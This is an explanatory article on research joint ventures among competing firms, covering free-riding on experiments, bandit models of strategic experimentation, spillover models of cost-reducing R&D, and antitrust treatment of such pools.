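# Research joint ventures and pooled experimentation among rival firms

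## What rival firms pool, and the argument for pooling

A research joint venture is an agreement by which separate firms share the cost, results or direction of research while still competing in the market. A venture with many members, and usually its own staff, budget or laboratory, is called a research consortium, and "pool" is short for any such arrangement. Firms in semiconductors, pharmaceuticals, aviation and, more recently, artificial intelligence have set up pools. *Vertical R&D Spillovers, Cooperation, Market Structure, and Innovation* (Atallah, 2000) cites a count by Hagedoorn and colleagues in which new technology partnerships of all kinds rose from 30–40 a year in the early 1970s to around 600 a year in the 1980s and 1990s.

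Cooperation between competitors raises more difficulties, for both the firms and competition authorities, than the many alliances between a firm and its supplier or customer. A firm usually gains when its supplier learns from its research, as Atallah points out, but usually loses when a competitor does.

### Costs, results, decisions and trials

Rivals can pool four things, in any combination. The simplest is cost, as when two firms each pay half of a laboratory's bill. *Commission Regulation (EU) 2023/1066* (2023) also covers "paid-for" research agreements, in which one party supplies the money and another does the work. Paying does not by itself give a firm access to the findings, so the regulation's exemption from competition law generally depends on the parties guaranteeing one another full access to the final results.

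Firms can also pool results while each pays for its own programme, and information may flow in only one direction. *Information Sharing and the Stability of Cooperation in Research Joint Ventures* (Atallah, 2000) reports a study by Mariti and Smiley of 70 agreements that European firms made in 1980. Of these, 41% were based on a one-way flow of information and 29% on a two-way exchange.

Firms that pool decisions agree on how much each will spend on research, aiming to raise their combined profit. They can do this without sharing their findings. They can also pool the trials themselves, running one experiment in a shared laboratory. Firms with joint laboratories tend to exchange information more fully than those with separate ones, according to work by Fransman that Atallah summarises, but separate laboratories seem to be the norm in Japanese cooperative research.

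Much of the economic literature uses "research joint venture" more narrowly. Hinloopen (1994), in *Subsidising Cooperative and Non-Cooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*, reserves the term for firms that share all their results but set their research budgets separately. Firms that set budgets jointly form an "R&D cartel", and firms that do both form an "RJV cartel". The distinction matters because whether a joint venture promotes research depends on what its members pool. Kamien, Muller and Zang (1992), in *Research Joint Ventures and R&D Cartels*, showed in theory that firms that share results but set budgets separately improve their technology less, and charge higher prices, than firms that do their research independently. A firm that must share every discovery with its rival has less reason to make one. But when all the firms in an industry share results and also set budgets jointly,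 prices are lower and profits higher than when they do only one of these or neither, a result that Kamien and Zang (1993) restate in *Competing Research Joint Ventures*.

### Neighbouring arrangements

If two battery makers agree to jointly fund tests of a new electrolyte that neither has yet made work, and to sell competing batteries afterwards, they have formed a research joint venture.

The *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors* (2000), issued by the Federal Trade Commission and the U.S. Department of Justice, distinguished collaborations from mergers by how much competition remained between the firms. Most mergers end that competition completely and permanently, while most collaborations preserve some of it and last for a limited time. The agencies would ordinarily treat a collaboration as a merger if it combined competitors' activities in a way that improved efficiency,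 eliminated all competition among them in the relevant market, and was not set to end within a limited period, generally ten years.

A licence gives permission to use something that already exists. For example, one battery maker may pay another a royalty on each battery that contains the other's patented electrode coating. In a patent pool, both makers bundle patents they already hold and offer the bundle to anyone for one fee. A research joint venture pays for knowledge that nobody yet has. Ventures often contain licences because a member may need a partner's older know-how to use the joint findings. The European Commission therefore expects members who will exploit the results separately to grant each other access to any indispensable know-how.

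A standards body sets specifications. The battery makers might meet there with device manufacturers to fix the dimensions of a cell, so that any brand fits any torch. The U.S. *National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993* defines a standards development organisation by its procedure: openness, a balance of interests, due process, appeals and consensus. It defines a joint venture by its purpose, which can range from theoretical analysis and experiment to prototype testing and production, or can simply be to collect and exchange research information. Two firms that pool only results can therefore count as a joint venture in American law, though not every economist would call them one.

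### Why a firm might wait

The usual case for pooling starts from the fact that firms can learn from experiments they did not pay for. Suppose a trial of the new electrolyte costs $6 million. Both battery makers will learn the result, because the one that doesn't run the trial can take apart its rival's new product or notice that the rival has dropped the idea. Allowing for the chance of failure, the result is worth $4 million to each.

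Suppose a trial costs 6 and is worth 4 to each of two rival firms. A firm that runs it alone loses 2, so neither does, even though the trial is worth 8 to them together. If they split the cost, each pays 3 and gains 1.

Now suppose the result is worth 7 to each firm. Either firm would pay the 6 for the trial if it had to, but it would gain only 1 by paying and 7 if its rival paid. Each therefore prefers to wait, and neither gets the result while both are waiting. If both give up waiting at the same time, they run the same trial twice and spend 12 in total.

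| What the firms do | Gain to each if the result is worth 4 | Gain to each if the result is worth 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither runs the trial | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| One runs it, the other watches | −2 and 4 | 1 and 7 |
| Both run the same trial separately | −2 and −2 | 1 and 1 |
| They split the cost of one trial | 1 and 1 | 4 and 4 |

Economists call it informational free-riding when a firm runs fewer trials than would be best for the firms jointly because it can learn from trials that others pay for. Failed trials matter as much as successful ones, since other firms can skip an approach that one firm has found doesn't work. Formal models of waiting also account for time, and in them each trial changes how likely the firms think the idea is to work.

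Without a pool, the trial never happens at a value of 4 but probably happens eventually at a value of 7. In the 7 column, a lone volunteer and its idle rival gain 8 between them, the same as if they split the cost, so a pool can only speed up the trial and prevent duplicate trials. A firm that expects its rival to run the trial soon gains more by waiting, for 7, than by joining a pool, for 4. The temptation to wait grows with the number of firms, because an outsider can watch the pool itself. Atallah notes that some firms do stay out to benefit without sharing costs or revealing their own technology. The findings of SEMATECH, the American semiconductor consortium, reached non-members as well as members. Atallah also cites Combs's examination of 27 cooperative research agreements, none of which included a whole industry.

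A rival usually learns only part of what a firm's research finds, not all of it as assumed so far. Economists call that fraction the spillover and write it as β, a number between 0 and 1. In *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (d'Aspremont and Jacquemin, 1988), on which much of this literature builds, research that lowers a firm's own unit cost by one dollar also lowers its rival's by β dollars, and the rival pays nothing for it.

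The battery makers face a different problem when β is small. Suppose the result is worth 7 to the firm that runs the trial, and only a tenth of that, 0.7, leaks to the other. Waiting now yields 0.7, while running one's own trial yields 1 after its cost of 6, so both firms run it in secret and spend 12 where 6 would do. Vertinsky (2015), in *Patents, Partnerships, and the Pre-Competitive Collaboration Myth in Pharmaceutical Innovation*, similarly describes drug companies as repeating one another's failures because each pursues its own programme and keeps the results to itself. A good pool helps here by cutting the number of trials, which may lower research spending, but it raises spending when firms experiment too little because results leak. A rise or fall in members' research budgets is therefore poor evidence on its own of whether a pool has worked.

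### Five premises

The example stacks the deck. Both firms see the result, it keeps its full value however many firms hold it, each pays its share, and they agree on nothing except the trial. To recommend pooling to real competitors, one has to defend five premises:

1. Rivals experiment too little, because the results of a trial spread to firms that did not pay for it.
2. Joint decisions about how much to experiment correct the shortfall.
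3. Competition in the market does not undo the correction.
4. Members do the agreed work and report what they find.
5. The venture does not become a means of restraining competition, and the law permits it.

The first two belong together because joint decisions address free-riding. In d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's two-firm analysis, firms that decide jointly how much research to do will do more than firms that decide separately when spillovers are large, and less when spillovers are small. An industry that keeps its secrets well may still want a pool to avoid duplication, but it cannot use free-riding to justify one. Some pools also involve no joint decisions about members' wider research. If a pool only splits the cost of a single project, each member is still free to cut its other research.

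Rival firms may refuse to fund a joint trial that would benefit them and their customers overall, because they will use the discovery to compete with each other. Suppose both battery makers adopt the new electrolyte and a price war passes half of the benefit to their customers. The result is then worth 2 to each firm instead of 4. Each firm's share of the trial's cost is 3, so they won't fund it, even though the trial would cost 6 in total and bring firms and customers a combined benefit of 8.

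On the fourth premise, a partner can easily see whether the 3 million has arrived, but it is much harder to tell whether the engineers on loan are any good or whether another firm has failed to report a promising side result. Atallah cites a finding by Bhattacharya and colleagues that some firms are reluctant to send their best researchers to a joint venture.

Firms that pool research may be tempted to cooperate on products too. D'Aspremont and Jacquemin observed some agreements in which companies share research but still compete in the market, and others in which they also set common product policies. Firms usually justify the second kind by saying that patents protect them poorly and that they can recover their research spending only by controlling the products together. That argument has some merit, but the arrangement can also be cover for a cartel. In Hinloopen's analysis, firms want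 to cooperate at as many stages as they can, however much their research spills over to rivals, so he thinks joint research needs close monitoring. The U.S. Congress excluded from its definition of a joint venture any agreement to divide a market, and any exchange of information on costs, sales or prices that the research does not reasonably require.

It is now less clear how American enforcers will apply such limits, because the two federal agencies withdrew their 2000 guidelines in December 2024. They have since opened a public inquiry into possible replacements. In response, the American Antitrust Institute urged them to preserve the old guidelines' key themes in its *AAI Comments on Revised Competitor Collaboration Guidelines* (2026).

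### What "precompetitive" means

Firms and officials often address worries about competition by limiting a pool to "precompetitive" research, whose results all members can use before they compete on products. They reason that if the findings give no member an edge over another, members have no motive to hide them and little opportunity to collude. Participants in drug research commonly agree not to patent such findings.

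It is hard to say where this research ends. At a workshop recorded in the Institute of Medicine's *Requisites for Successful Precompetitive Collaboration* (2011), Aidan Power of the drug company Pfizer said precompetitive research could include basic biology, the understanding of disease, biomarkers of prognosis (measurable signs of how an illness will progress) and even patients' responses to drugs. A few years earlier, he said, Pfizer would have firmly classed chemistry and product quality as competitive, but even that was now in doubt, partly because the company could no longer afford to patent everything.

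The boundary of precompetitive research also differs between firms. A drug company uses biomarkers as an input and would like them to be free. A diagnostics company may sell tests based on them, so a pool that made them free would give away the company's product. At the same workshop, Marcia Eisenberg of LabCorp, a large testing company, explained that competing laboratories often use the same technology and distinguish themselves by their operating procedures, which an outsider might consider routine. Vertinsky concludes that large drug companies, which most of these partnerships need as participants, have much influence over what counts as precompetitive, and that they use it with their own strategies in mind.

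Europe's Innovative Medicines Initiative uses a set procedure to decide what firms will pool. People from several companies first formulate a research topic and deal with intellectual property among themselves, and only then do academic groups respond, according to a participant in the workshop summarized in the Institute of Medicine's *Establishing Precompetitive Collaborations to Stimulate Genomics-Driven Product Development* (2011). This gives a workable limit on what is pooled, but the companies set it. When someone at the workshop proposed extending that limit to the first clinical evidence that a drug works, Stephen Eck of Eli Lilly objected that a successful drug would immediately become generic, and nobody would pay for the large final trials.

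More fundamentally, Vertinsky argues that the concept steers cooperation towards the areas that need it least. Firms most readily agree to call research precompetitive when they already share it or would not have patented it. Sharing the knowledge they guard, such as which drug candidates have failed and why, would often prevent the most wasted work. If she is right, a precompetitive pool that runs smoothly is weak evidence for the first premise, because its members may never have had much reason to wait for one another.

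## Why each firm waits for the others' trials, and how far a pool corrects it

The two battery makers above faced a single trial with an immediate result. Most research takes many attempts, and after each failure a firm has to decide whether to keep funding the idea. Economists model that decision as a two-armed bandit problem, named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". A gambler repeatedly chooses between a lever with a known payout and a lever with an unknown one. The gambler can learn about the unknown lever only by pulling it, which means giving up the known payout for that turn.

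Bolton and Harris (1999), in *Strategic Experimentation*, modeled several gamblers who play identical machines and watch one another's results. Everyone learns from each pull, so each gambler is tempted to free-ride on the others' experiments. Keller, Rady and Cripps (2005), in *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits*, simplified the model so that a single success shows the unknown lever is good. The formulas are short enough to follow by hand and can be used to quantify the first two premises, that rivals experiment too little and that deciding jointly corrects this.

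### The cutoff belief

Suppose now that four battery makers each have one research team. A team that improves existing batteries earns its firm a guaranteed income of s = 1 (say, $1 million) a year. It could instead work on the new electrolyte, which is either good for all four firms or bad for all four. A bad electrolyte never pays anything. If it is good, a full-time team has successes at random at a rate of λ = 0.2 a year, or one every five years on average. Each success is worth 10, so a good electrolyte yields g = 2 a year on average. The firms discount future income at r = 0.1 a year and initially believe the electrolyte is good with probability p = 0.5.

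The first success proves that the electrolyte is good, and all four teams then work on it permanently. Until then, every month without a success makes the firms a little more pessimistic. By Bayes' rule, T firm-years of work without a success multiply the odds that the electrolyte is good, p/(1 − p), by e^(−λT). A firm-year is one team working full time for a year.

A team on the electrolyte earns gp a year in expectation, so moving it there costs the firm s − gp. At a belief of 0.5 the cost is zero. Below 0.5 the firm sacrifices income in order to learn, and in return it has a chance of λp a year of a success. A success lifts a firm's income from s to g for good, which is worth (g − s)/r today. When N firms decide jointly, they count that gain N times, because all of them can use the discovery. They carry on until the cost of a little more work equals its expected benefit:

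s − gp = Nλp(g − s)/r

Solving for p gives the cutoff belief, the probability of success below which the firms stop experimenting:

p = rs / (rg + Nλ(g − s))

The equation has no term for the extra work failing, because at the cutoff the firms would then stop and earn s, as they would have without the extra work. With the numbers above, a lone firm stops at a belief of 0.25. A pool of four stops at 0.10, where moving one team to the electrolyte costs its firm 0.8 a year and brings each of the four firms an expected benefit of 0.2.

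### Why separate firms give up early

Keller and colleagues looked for Markov equilibria among firms that decide separately. In these equilibria, each firm bases its effort only on the current belief, not on who did what in the past, and no firm can gain by changing its plan. All four firms see every trial and every result. They stop at a belief of 0.25, the same as a lone firm, even though each has three rivals to learn from.

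A firm might be tempted to continue at a belief of 0.24 after its rivals have stopped. If its work fails, everyone becomes slightly more pessimistic and the rivals stay out. If its work succeeds, it knows that the electrolyte is good and has nothing left to learn from its rivals. It therefore faces the same choice as a lone firm, which would have stopped. Its work would benefit the other three firms, but it doesn't take that benefit into account. The four firms can't all stop earlier either, say at 0.30, because each would then be effectively alone and would gain by starting again. Adding more firms wouldn't change the total amount of work done before they all give up.

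The believed probability that an electrolyte is good falls from 0.5 to 0.25 after about 5.5 firm-years without a success, and to 0.10 after about 11. A good electrolyte has a 1 in 3 chance of producing no success in 5.5 firm-years and a 1 in 9 chance in 11, so separate firms abandon a third of the good ideas that start at even odds, while a pool abandons a ninth.

These figures depend on the made-up payoffs. If a good electrolyte were worth 10 a year instead of 2, separate firms would abandon only 1 good idea in 27, and the pool 1 in 81. The pool still cuts the risk to a third, since the ratio of the two risks is (r + λ)/(r + Nλ) whatever the values of s and g, but there is much less risk to cut when the prize is large. The good ideas an industry loses by stopping early are therefore mostly those that would be only moderately better than what the firms already have.

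A pool that leaves some firms out corrects less of the problem. If only two of the four battery makers joined, they would count only their own gains. They would stop testing an idea once their belief that it was good fell to about 0.17, and would abandon a fifth of good ideas. The two outsiders would learn everything the members learned.

The terms of the agreement matter as much as its membership. Results are already public in this model, so a pool that only shared them would change nothing. Heidhues, Rady and Strack (2015), in *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs*, found that in a version with public results, firms that can coordinate through a mediator still stop where a lone firm would. The battery makers have to commit to a level of effort. They could also agree to split the net cost of every team's work on the electrolyte four ways. Each firm would then pay a quarter of the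 cost of its own team's work while keeping its own share of the benefit, and would be willing to continue down to 0.10.

Hörner, Klein and Rady (2021) showed in *Overcoming Free-Riding in Bandit Games* that firms can reach the efficient outcome without a contract in some equilibria where they punish a shirker by ceasing to experiment. But when one success settles the matter, as it does here, punishment prevents only the delay, and firms still stop experimenting too early.

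### Delay

Separate firms also work too slowly before they reach their cutoff. A pool puts all four teams on the electrolyte at once and keeps them there until it succeeds or gives up. Separate firms that all follow the same plan work at full effort only while the belief is above about 0.47. Below that level, each firm does just enough to leave its rivals indifferent between working and waiting, and that amount falls quickly. The table applies the formulas of Keller and colleagues to the four battery makers, assuming that no firm succeeds.

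| Belief that the electrolyte is good | Years until a pool reaches it | Years until separate firms reach it | Effort each separate firm still makes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 15% |
| 0.35 | 0.8 | 4.5 | 5% |
| 0.30 | 1.1 | 18 | 1% |
| 0.25 | 1.4 | never quite | none |
| 0.10 | 2.7 | never | none |

After 18 years, the separate firms have learned what a pool would have learned in just over one. They never formally abandon the idea, and an observer would see four companies, each with a small electrolyte programme and few results.

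The two losses together are large compared with what is at stake. A firm that ignores the electrolyte can expect the equivalent of a steady yearly income of 1.00, and a firm investigating it alone can expect 1.19. With four separate firms, each can expect 1.22. The free information from three rivals adds only 0.03 because every firm responds to it by experimenting less. In a pool, each firm can expect 1.34. Even a firm that learned the truth about the electrolyte on the first day, at no cost, would expect only 1.50.

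Firms can do better by taking turns. Keller and colleagues constructed equilibria in which one firm works on the risky idea while others wait, and then they switch roles. At least one team is always working, so the four battery makers would reach 0.25 within 5.5 years. They learn faster when they share the work more evenly. However, the firms cannot remain pioneer and follower permanently. The follower has better prospects than the pioneer because it gets the same information without paying for it, and in this model a firm with better prospects is more willing to experiment. When beliefs are more optimistic, the follower will therefore want to work on the idea whatever its rival does, and the rival will then prefer to wait.

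Turn-taking of this kind speeds up the work but doesn't increase the total amount. The exception is when firms swap roles infinitely often, in ever shorter turns, so that no firm ever faces a last turn. The total can then come close to what a pool would do, though the work still happens too slowly. Hörner and colleagues regard these equilibria as a quirk of continuous time, with no equivalent when firms can change their plans only at set intervals. Real firms, which have annual budgets and teams to hire, surely face that limit.

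### When rivals encourage one another

The prospect of learning from rivals can also lead a firm to experiment more. Bolton and Harris noticed that a firm may experiment now to get others to experiment sooner, because it will learn from their results too. They called this the encouragement effect. In their model firms also free-ride, and experimentation in every Markov equilibrium still falls short of what the firms would choose together.

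Keller and Rady (2010) explain in *Strategic experimentation with Poisson bandits* that the effect occurs only if a firm's trial makes its rivals more likely to experiment later and those later trials are of some use to the firm. The four battery makers do not meet the second condition, because the first success leaves nothing more to learn. Keller and Rady therefore changed the model so that a bad idea also produces occasional successes. One success then makes every firm more optimistic without settling the question, so a pioneer can get its rivals to resume experimenting and learn from their results. In every Markov equilibrium of that version, at least one firm keeps experimenting at beliefs where a lone firm would have stopped.

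Research often looks more like this second version, because a promising result in one laboratory may be a fluke, and others have to try the idea before anyone is sure. A pool still helps even when firms encourage one another to experiment. In a numerical example with five firms by Hörner and colleagues, a lone firm stops when its belief falls to 0.45, separate firms following a common plan stop at 0.40, and a pool stops at 0.27. Encouragement closes less than a third of the gap between a lone firm and a pool, and the separate firms still work too slowly before they stop.

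The encouragement effect also requires that firms care about when they learn. Keller and Rady (2020), in *Undiscounted Bandit Games*, found that it disappears among firms that value future income as highly as present income, while free-riding remains. Such firms gain nothing from bringing their rivals' discoveries forward.

Encouragement could be stronger where discoveries build on one another. *Strategic Exploration for Innovation* (Li, 2021) models innovators who divide their resources between exploring, which adds to public knowledge, and exploiting what they already know, which brings them private returns. Spillovers make knowledge accumulate faster, and the prospect of better innovations later gives each innovator more reason to explore now. Li concludes that this feedback can offset much of the free-riding. If so, the first premise is weaker for a research programme with many steps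 than for a single yes-or-no question such as whether an electrolyte works.

### Trials that reveal failures

Some trials mainly show what goes wrong. *Breakdowns* (Keller and Rady, 2015) gives the example of aircraft makers replacing nickel–cadmium batteries with lighter lithium-ion ones. After lithium-ion batteries were suspected of causing a series of fires on Boeing's 787, Airbus went back to nickel–cadmium for its A350. Here the firms learn from accidents, and a year without one makes them more optimistic about the new batteries.

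To compare this with the earlier case, suppose the old technology costs each of four firms 1 a year. The new one costs nothing if it is good. If it is bad, it breaks down once every five years on average, each breakdown costs 10, and a single breakdown proves it bad. The discount rate is again 0.1. A lone firm will try the new technology if it puts the chance that the technology is good at 0.25 or more, and a pool of four will try it at 0.10 or more, the same thresholds as before.

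But firms now become more confident as long as nothing breaks, so those that start continue until there is a breakdown. Free-riding affects whether and how fast they begin. With these numbers, Keller and Rady's formulas imply that four separate firms will start at a belief of about 0.19, lower than a lone firm would. A firm that runs the new technology without trouble makes its rivals more willing to use it, and it then benefits from their experience. This encouragement effect is present even though a single breakdown is conclusive.

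Separate firms still never try ideas with a starting belief between 0.10 and 0.19, which a pool would try. Between 0.19 and about 0.44, they start with only part of their effort. Above 0.44, they do exactly what a pool would do. So at even odds, four firms watching for breakdowns don't need a pool to decide how much to experiment, but without a pool, four firms waiting for a breakthrough abandon a third of their good ideas.

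Firms in the middle range would turn down a small piece of free evidence about the technology, because their rivals' reaction to it would do them more harm than the evidence does good. A pool that shared a little data and left each member to set its own effort might therefore make its members worse off. A larger body of evidence, such as a sustained record of operation, does lower costs on average. Keller and Rady also considered technologies that sometimes fail even when they are good. Separate firms again start at lower beliefs than a lone firm and at higher ones than a pool, though the cutoff no longer has a simple formula.

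### Evidence outside the model

Hoelzemann and Klein (2021), in *Bandits in the lab*, had volunteers play the game of Keller and colleagues. The players' behaviour was consistent with strategic free-riding, which supports the first premise. They also changed their actions often, and sometimes one player kept experimenting alone. Hörner and colleagues acknowledge that the volunteers did not adopt the efficient equilibrium with punishments, and that their turn-taking looked more like a Markov equilibrium. Apparently, people don't reach an efficient equilibrium just because one exists, which strengthens the case for a formal agreement.

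An oil company can learn by waiting to see whether its neighbours strike oil, because nearby sites tend to have similar geology. Hodgson (2024), in *Information Externalities, Free Riding, and Optimal Exploration in the UK Oil Industry*, used records of offshore drilling to estimate how companies weigh drilling now against waiting. In simulations with the estimated model, removing the incentive to free-ride raised the industry's surplus by 52%, while letting information flow perfectly between firms raised it by 24%. This fits the theory, which puts more emphasis on making decisions jointly than on sharing results. Sharing still has considerable value here, unlike in the bandit model, where every firm already sees all the results. The figures come from simulations, not from an actual pool. Oil is also a favourable case for pooling, because companies sell into a world market and one company's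 discovery does little to reduce the price another receives.

Oil companies can also drill too much. Hendricks and Kovenock (1989), in *Asymmetric Information, Information Externalities, and Efficiency*, studied firms that each begin with some private information about an area. These firms tend to drill too little if they think a large deposit is unlikely, and too much if they think it is likely. Bargaining over the information, with clear property rights in it, can cure the underdrilling but not the overdrilling, because in that case firms gain by keeping what they know to themselves. The first premise therefore looks soundest for ideas that seem unpromising, and a pool formed around an idea that everyone already favours may have to deal with too many trials rather than too few.

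### What the result assumes

The four-firm result assumes that every firm can observe its rivals' trials and their outcomes. Firms that can hide their effort or findings can undermine a pool in other ways, and a contract on effort does little if nobody can check that effort. The result also assumes that trials never duplicate one another, since each team has its own independent chance of success. A real pool may save money by preventing repetition, a benefit not counted in the figures above.

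So far the firms have also been equal. *Strategic experimentation with asymmetric players* (Das, Klein and Schmid, 2019) lets one of two firms be better at research. All the Markov equilibria have the same total amount of experimentation and differ only in its expected speed. In Das, Klein and Schmid (2024), the firms differ instead in what they earn from the safe option. When that difference is large enough, there is an equilibrium in which each firm stops experimenting at its own cutoff, and the firm with the better safe option experiments less. Das, Klein and Schmid offer this as a reason why new technologies often come from startups and not from market leaders. The result also suggests a difficulty for consortia of large incumbents, whose members have the most to give up by experimenting and may disagree about when to stop.

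In the model, nobody outside the four firms gains or loses, so when Keller and colleagues call the pool's choice efficient, they mean efficient for the firms. A pool that counts only its members' profits will still give up too soon if customers would benefit from a better battery. If failed trials injure bystanders, it may experiment too much, and more than separate firms would.

Finally, the pool's decision to continue down to a belief of 0.10 depends on a good electrolyte being worth 2 a year to each firm, however many others adopt it. With a price war like the one in the earlier example, each firm would expect less from a success and the pool would stop sooner.

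## Cost sharing, result sharing and competition in the market

If both battery makers cut their costs, both produce more, the price falls, and much of the benefit goes to customers. According to the third premise, this competition does not undo the correction from joint decisions.

In d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model, research always works, so the model includes no uncertainty or learning over time. It is mainly about what happens once the results reach the market.

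### Research followed by competition

Two battery makers first choose how much research to do, then see each other's costs and choose how many batteries to make. The price is P = a − bQ, where Q is their combined output. Firm i's research takes x_i off its own unit cost, and its rival's research takes off a further βx_j, so each battery costs A − x_i − βx_j to make. The research costs γx_i²/2, so each extra dollar of saving costs more than the last.

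For example, let a = 20, A = 10, b = 1 and γ = 2. Nobody will pay more than $20 for a battery, and a battery costs $10 to make before any research. The price falls by $1 for every extra million batteries sold. Cutting the unit cost by x dollars takes x² million dollars of research.

The solution starts from the market and works backwards. Once costs are settled, each firm picks its most profitable output given what the other produces, which is

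q_i = [(a − A) + (2 − β)x_i + (2β − 1)x_j] / 3b

and it earns bq_i² from sales. When a firm takes a dollar off its own cost, it makes 2/3b more batteries, and its rival, facing a lower price, makes 1/3b fewer. But β dollars of the saving also leak to the rival, which pushes the rival's output up by 2β/3b and the firm's own output down by β/3b. Altogether the firm's output rises by (2 − β)/3b, and its rival's output changes by (2β − 1)/3b.

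A firm deciding alone keeps going until one more dollar of saving costs as much as it adds to the firm's own profit. With identical firms, each does

x = (a − A)(2 − β) / (4.5bγ − (2 − β)(1 + β))

Firms that decide jointly also count what the research does to the other firm. They add 2β − 1 to 2 − β, which makes 1 + β, and each does

x = (a − A)(1 + β) / (4.5bγ − (1 + β)²)

The extra term is positive only if β is above 1/2. Below that, a firm's research hurts its rival by taking business more than it helps the rival through leaked knowledge, so firms that care about their combined profit do less research. Above 1/2, the rival gains on balance, so firms do more research when they decide jointly.

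| Spillover β | Research per firm, separate decisions | Research per firm, joint decisions | Price, separate | Price, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.63 | 1.59 | $11.23 | $12.06 |
| 0.5 | 2.22 | 2.22 | $11.11 | $11.11 |
| 0.8 | 1.75 | 3.13 | $11.23 | $9.58 |
| 1 | 1.43 | 4.00 | $11.43 | $8.00 |

At a spillover of 0.2, joint decisions cut research by 40% and make batteries more expensive, but they raise each firm's profit from $12.3 million to $13.2 million. At 0.8, they raise it from $16.2 million to $17.4 million, and customers gain as well. Firms want to decide jointly in both cases, so their support for a pool doesn't indicate whether it will increase research.

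The threshold of 1/2 applies to identical products. Hinloopen (1998), in *Strategic R&D Cooperatives*, extended the model to products that differ and found that the threshold depends on how much they differ. If firms choose quantities and their batteries are only half as substitutable as identical ones, the threshold falls to 1/4. If firms' products don't compete at all, joint decisions raise research whenever there is any leak.

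### Sharing results, budgets or both

The last row of the table describes firms that share everything they find. Kamien and colleagues used this possibility to compare four arrangements. Suppose a fifth of each battery maker's results would leak even without sharing. If the firms keep their results and budgets separate, each does 2.63 units of research. If they only set budgets jointly, which is called an R&D cartel, each does 1.59. If they share all their results but keep separate budgets, each does 1.43. If they share all their results and set budgets jointly, each does 4.00.

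Sharing results alone therefore produces the least research of the four. Each firm now benefits in full from both programmes, which makes up for some of the lost effort but not all of it. The unit cost falls by $2.86, compared with $3.16 when the firms work separately, and the price is 20 cents higher.

An agreement to share research results while each firm sets its own budget can be stable and popular with its members even when it reduces innovation. *Cooperation in the Classroom* (Goeree and Hinloopen, 2005) works through a version of Kamien and colleagues' model with two firms, in which results do not leak between them without an agreement. When the firms begin sharing results, research spending per firm drops from 18.4 to 1.8. Profit per firm rises from 23.0 to 29.9, mostly because the firms stop trying to outspend each other, while the benefit to customers falls from 82.7 to 63.3.

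As with the four firms' trials, sharing costs can correct the incentive without a joint budget. If the two battery makers share all results and each pays half of the total cost of research, each will choose to do 4.00, the amount the two would choose together. *An Analysis of Cooperative Research and Development* (Katz 1986) derives this result for any number of firms. In Katz's model, firms do more research if they share costs without changing how much leaks to rivals, and less if they share more results without sharing costs. A common way to share results without sharing costs is a royalty-free cross-licence, which lets every member use the others' inventions for free. Katz found that such a licence lowers innovation among any number of firms, even though it makes each dollar of research more productive.

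Cost sharing can also discourage research. If research results don't leak between firms, members can agree that a firm which does more research must pay the others on top of its own costs. Katz thought this restraint would not be a problem as long as each member remained free to do research outside the agreement.

### How research leaks

The jump from 2.63 to 4.00 in a full pool, which appears to strongly support the third premise, depends on an easily missed detail of the model. Amir (1998), in *Modelling Imperfectly Appropriable R&D via Spillovers*, compared this model with that of Kamien and colleagues and found that the two models' conclusions and policy advice partly conflict.

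In d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model, a share β of each firm's research results leaks to its rival. If each firm's research saves $4 a battery and everything leaks, each firm saves $8. The two laboratories cost $16 million each, or $32 million together, while one laboratory aiming for the whole $8 would cost $64 million. Splitting the work halves the cost because each laboratory stays on the cheap part of its cost curve and the savings add up without overlap. With a fixed total budget, two leaky laboratories save each firm more per battery than one shared laboratory whenever β is above about 0.41.

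In Kamien and colleagues' model, a firm that spends y_i on R&D while its rival spends y_j gets the same result as if it had spent y_i + βy_j alone, where β is the share of the rival's spending that spills over. With full sharing (β = 1), two laboratories that spend $32 million each achieve the same result as one laboratory that spends $64 million.

In *On additive spillovers and returns to scale in R&D*, Amir, Jin and Troege proposed a test for such models. A given budget should always reduce costs more in one laboratory than when split between two that learn from each other only through natural leaks. Models in which R&D spending spills over broadly pass this test, but those in which results spill over generally fail it if research has diminishing returns. In a working paper, Amir called d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model invalid for large spillovers, where the case for pooling is supposed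 to be strongest. Amir softened this to "of questionable validity" in the journal version.

The table shows both models applied to the two battery makers, with the same demand, the same research cost for a firm working alone, and a natural leak of 0.2.

| Arrangement | Cut in unit cost if results leak (d'Aspremont and Jacquemin) | Cut in unit cost if spending leaks (Kamien and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
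| Separate results, separate budgets | $3.16 | $2.50 |
| Separate results, joint budgets | $1.90 | $1.54 |
| Shared results, separate budgets | $2.86 | $1.25 |
| Shared results, joint budgets | $8.00 | $2.86 |

In both models, the full pool performs best and sharing results alone does worse than not cooperating. Joint budgets raise research only when β exceeds 1/2 in both, because that threshold comes from competition in the market, which has the same form in each model. A full pool more than doubles the cost reduction if results leak, but increases it by only 14% if spending leaks, in which case each firm's research bill also falls from $5.2 million to $4.1 million.

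In the second model, customers gain nothing from a full pool when there is no natural leak. In Goeree and Hinloopen's figures, the pool halves spending per firm, from 18.4 to 9.2, but leaves costs, output and the benefit to customers unchanged. All the gain comes from not paying for the same work twice.

The better model depends on the research. If two laboratories tend to find different improvements that a battery maker can combine, adding their results makes sense. If they are largely working through the same ideas, the second model is better, and it seems the safer assumption for rivals with similar products and similarly trained engineers.

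Amir called the two models fundamentally different, and the table supports this. Lambertini and Rossini (2004), in *The gains from cooperative R&D with a concave technology and spillovers*, instead say Amir showed that the models are equivalent after a change of units. Their own model uses a third cost function, in which no amount of research can reduce production costs to zero. In this model, at any level of spillover, two firms that split the cost of a single laboratory equally earn more than separate firms, and society as a whole is better off.

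### More firms, and firms outside the pool

As the number of firms grows, competition passes more of any shared cost saving on to buyers. With two battery makers, the price falls by two-thirds of a saving they both make, and with four it falls by four-fifths. Sharing results but not research costs is therefore much more damaging when there are more firms. In Kamien and colleagues' model with four firms and a leak of 0.2 between each pair, separate research cuts the unit cost by $1.57, sharing results with separate budgets cuts it by only $0.42, and a full pool cuts it by $1.90.

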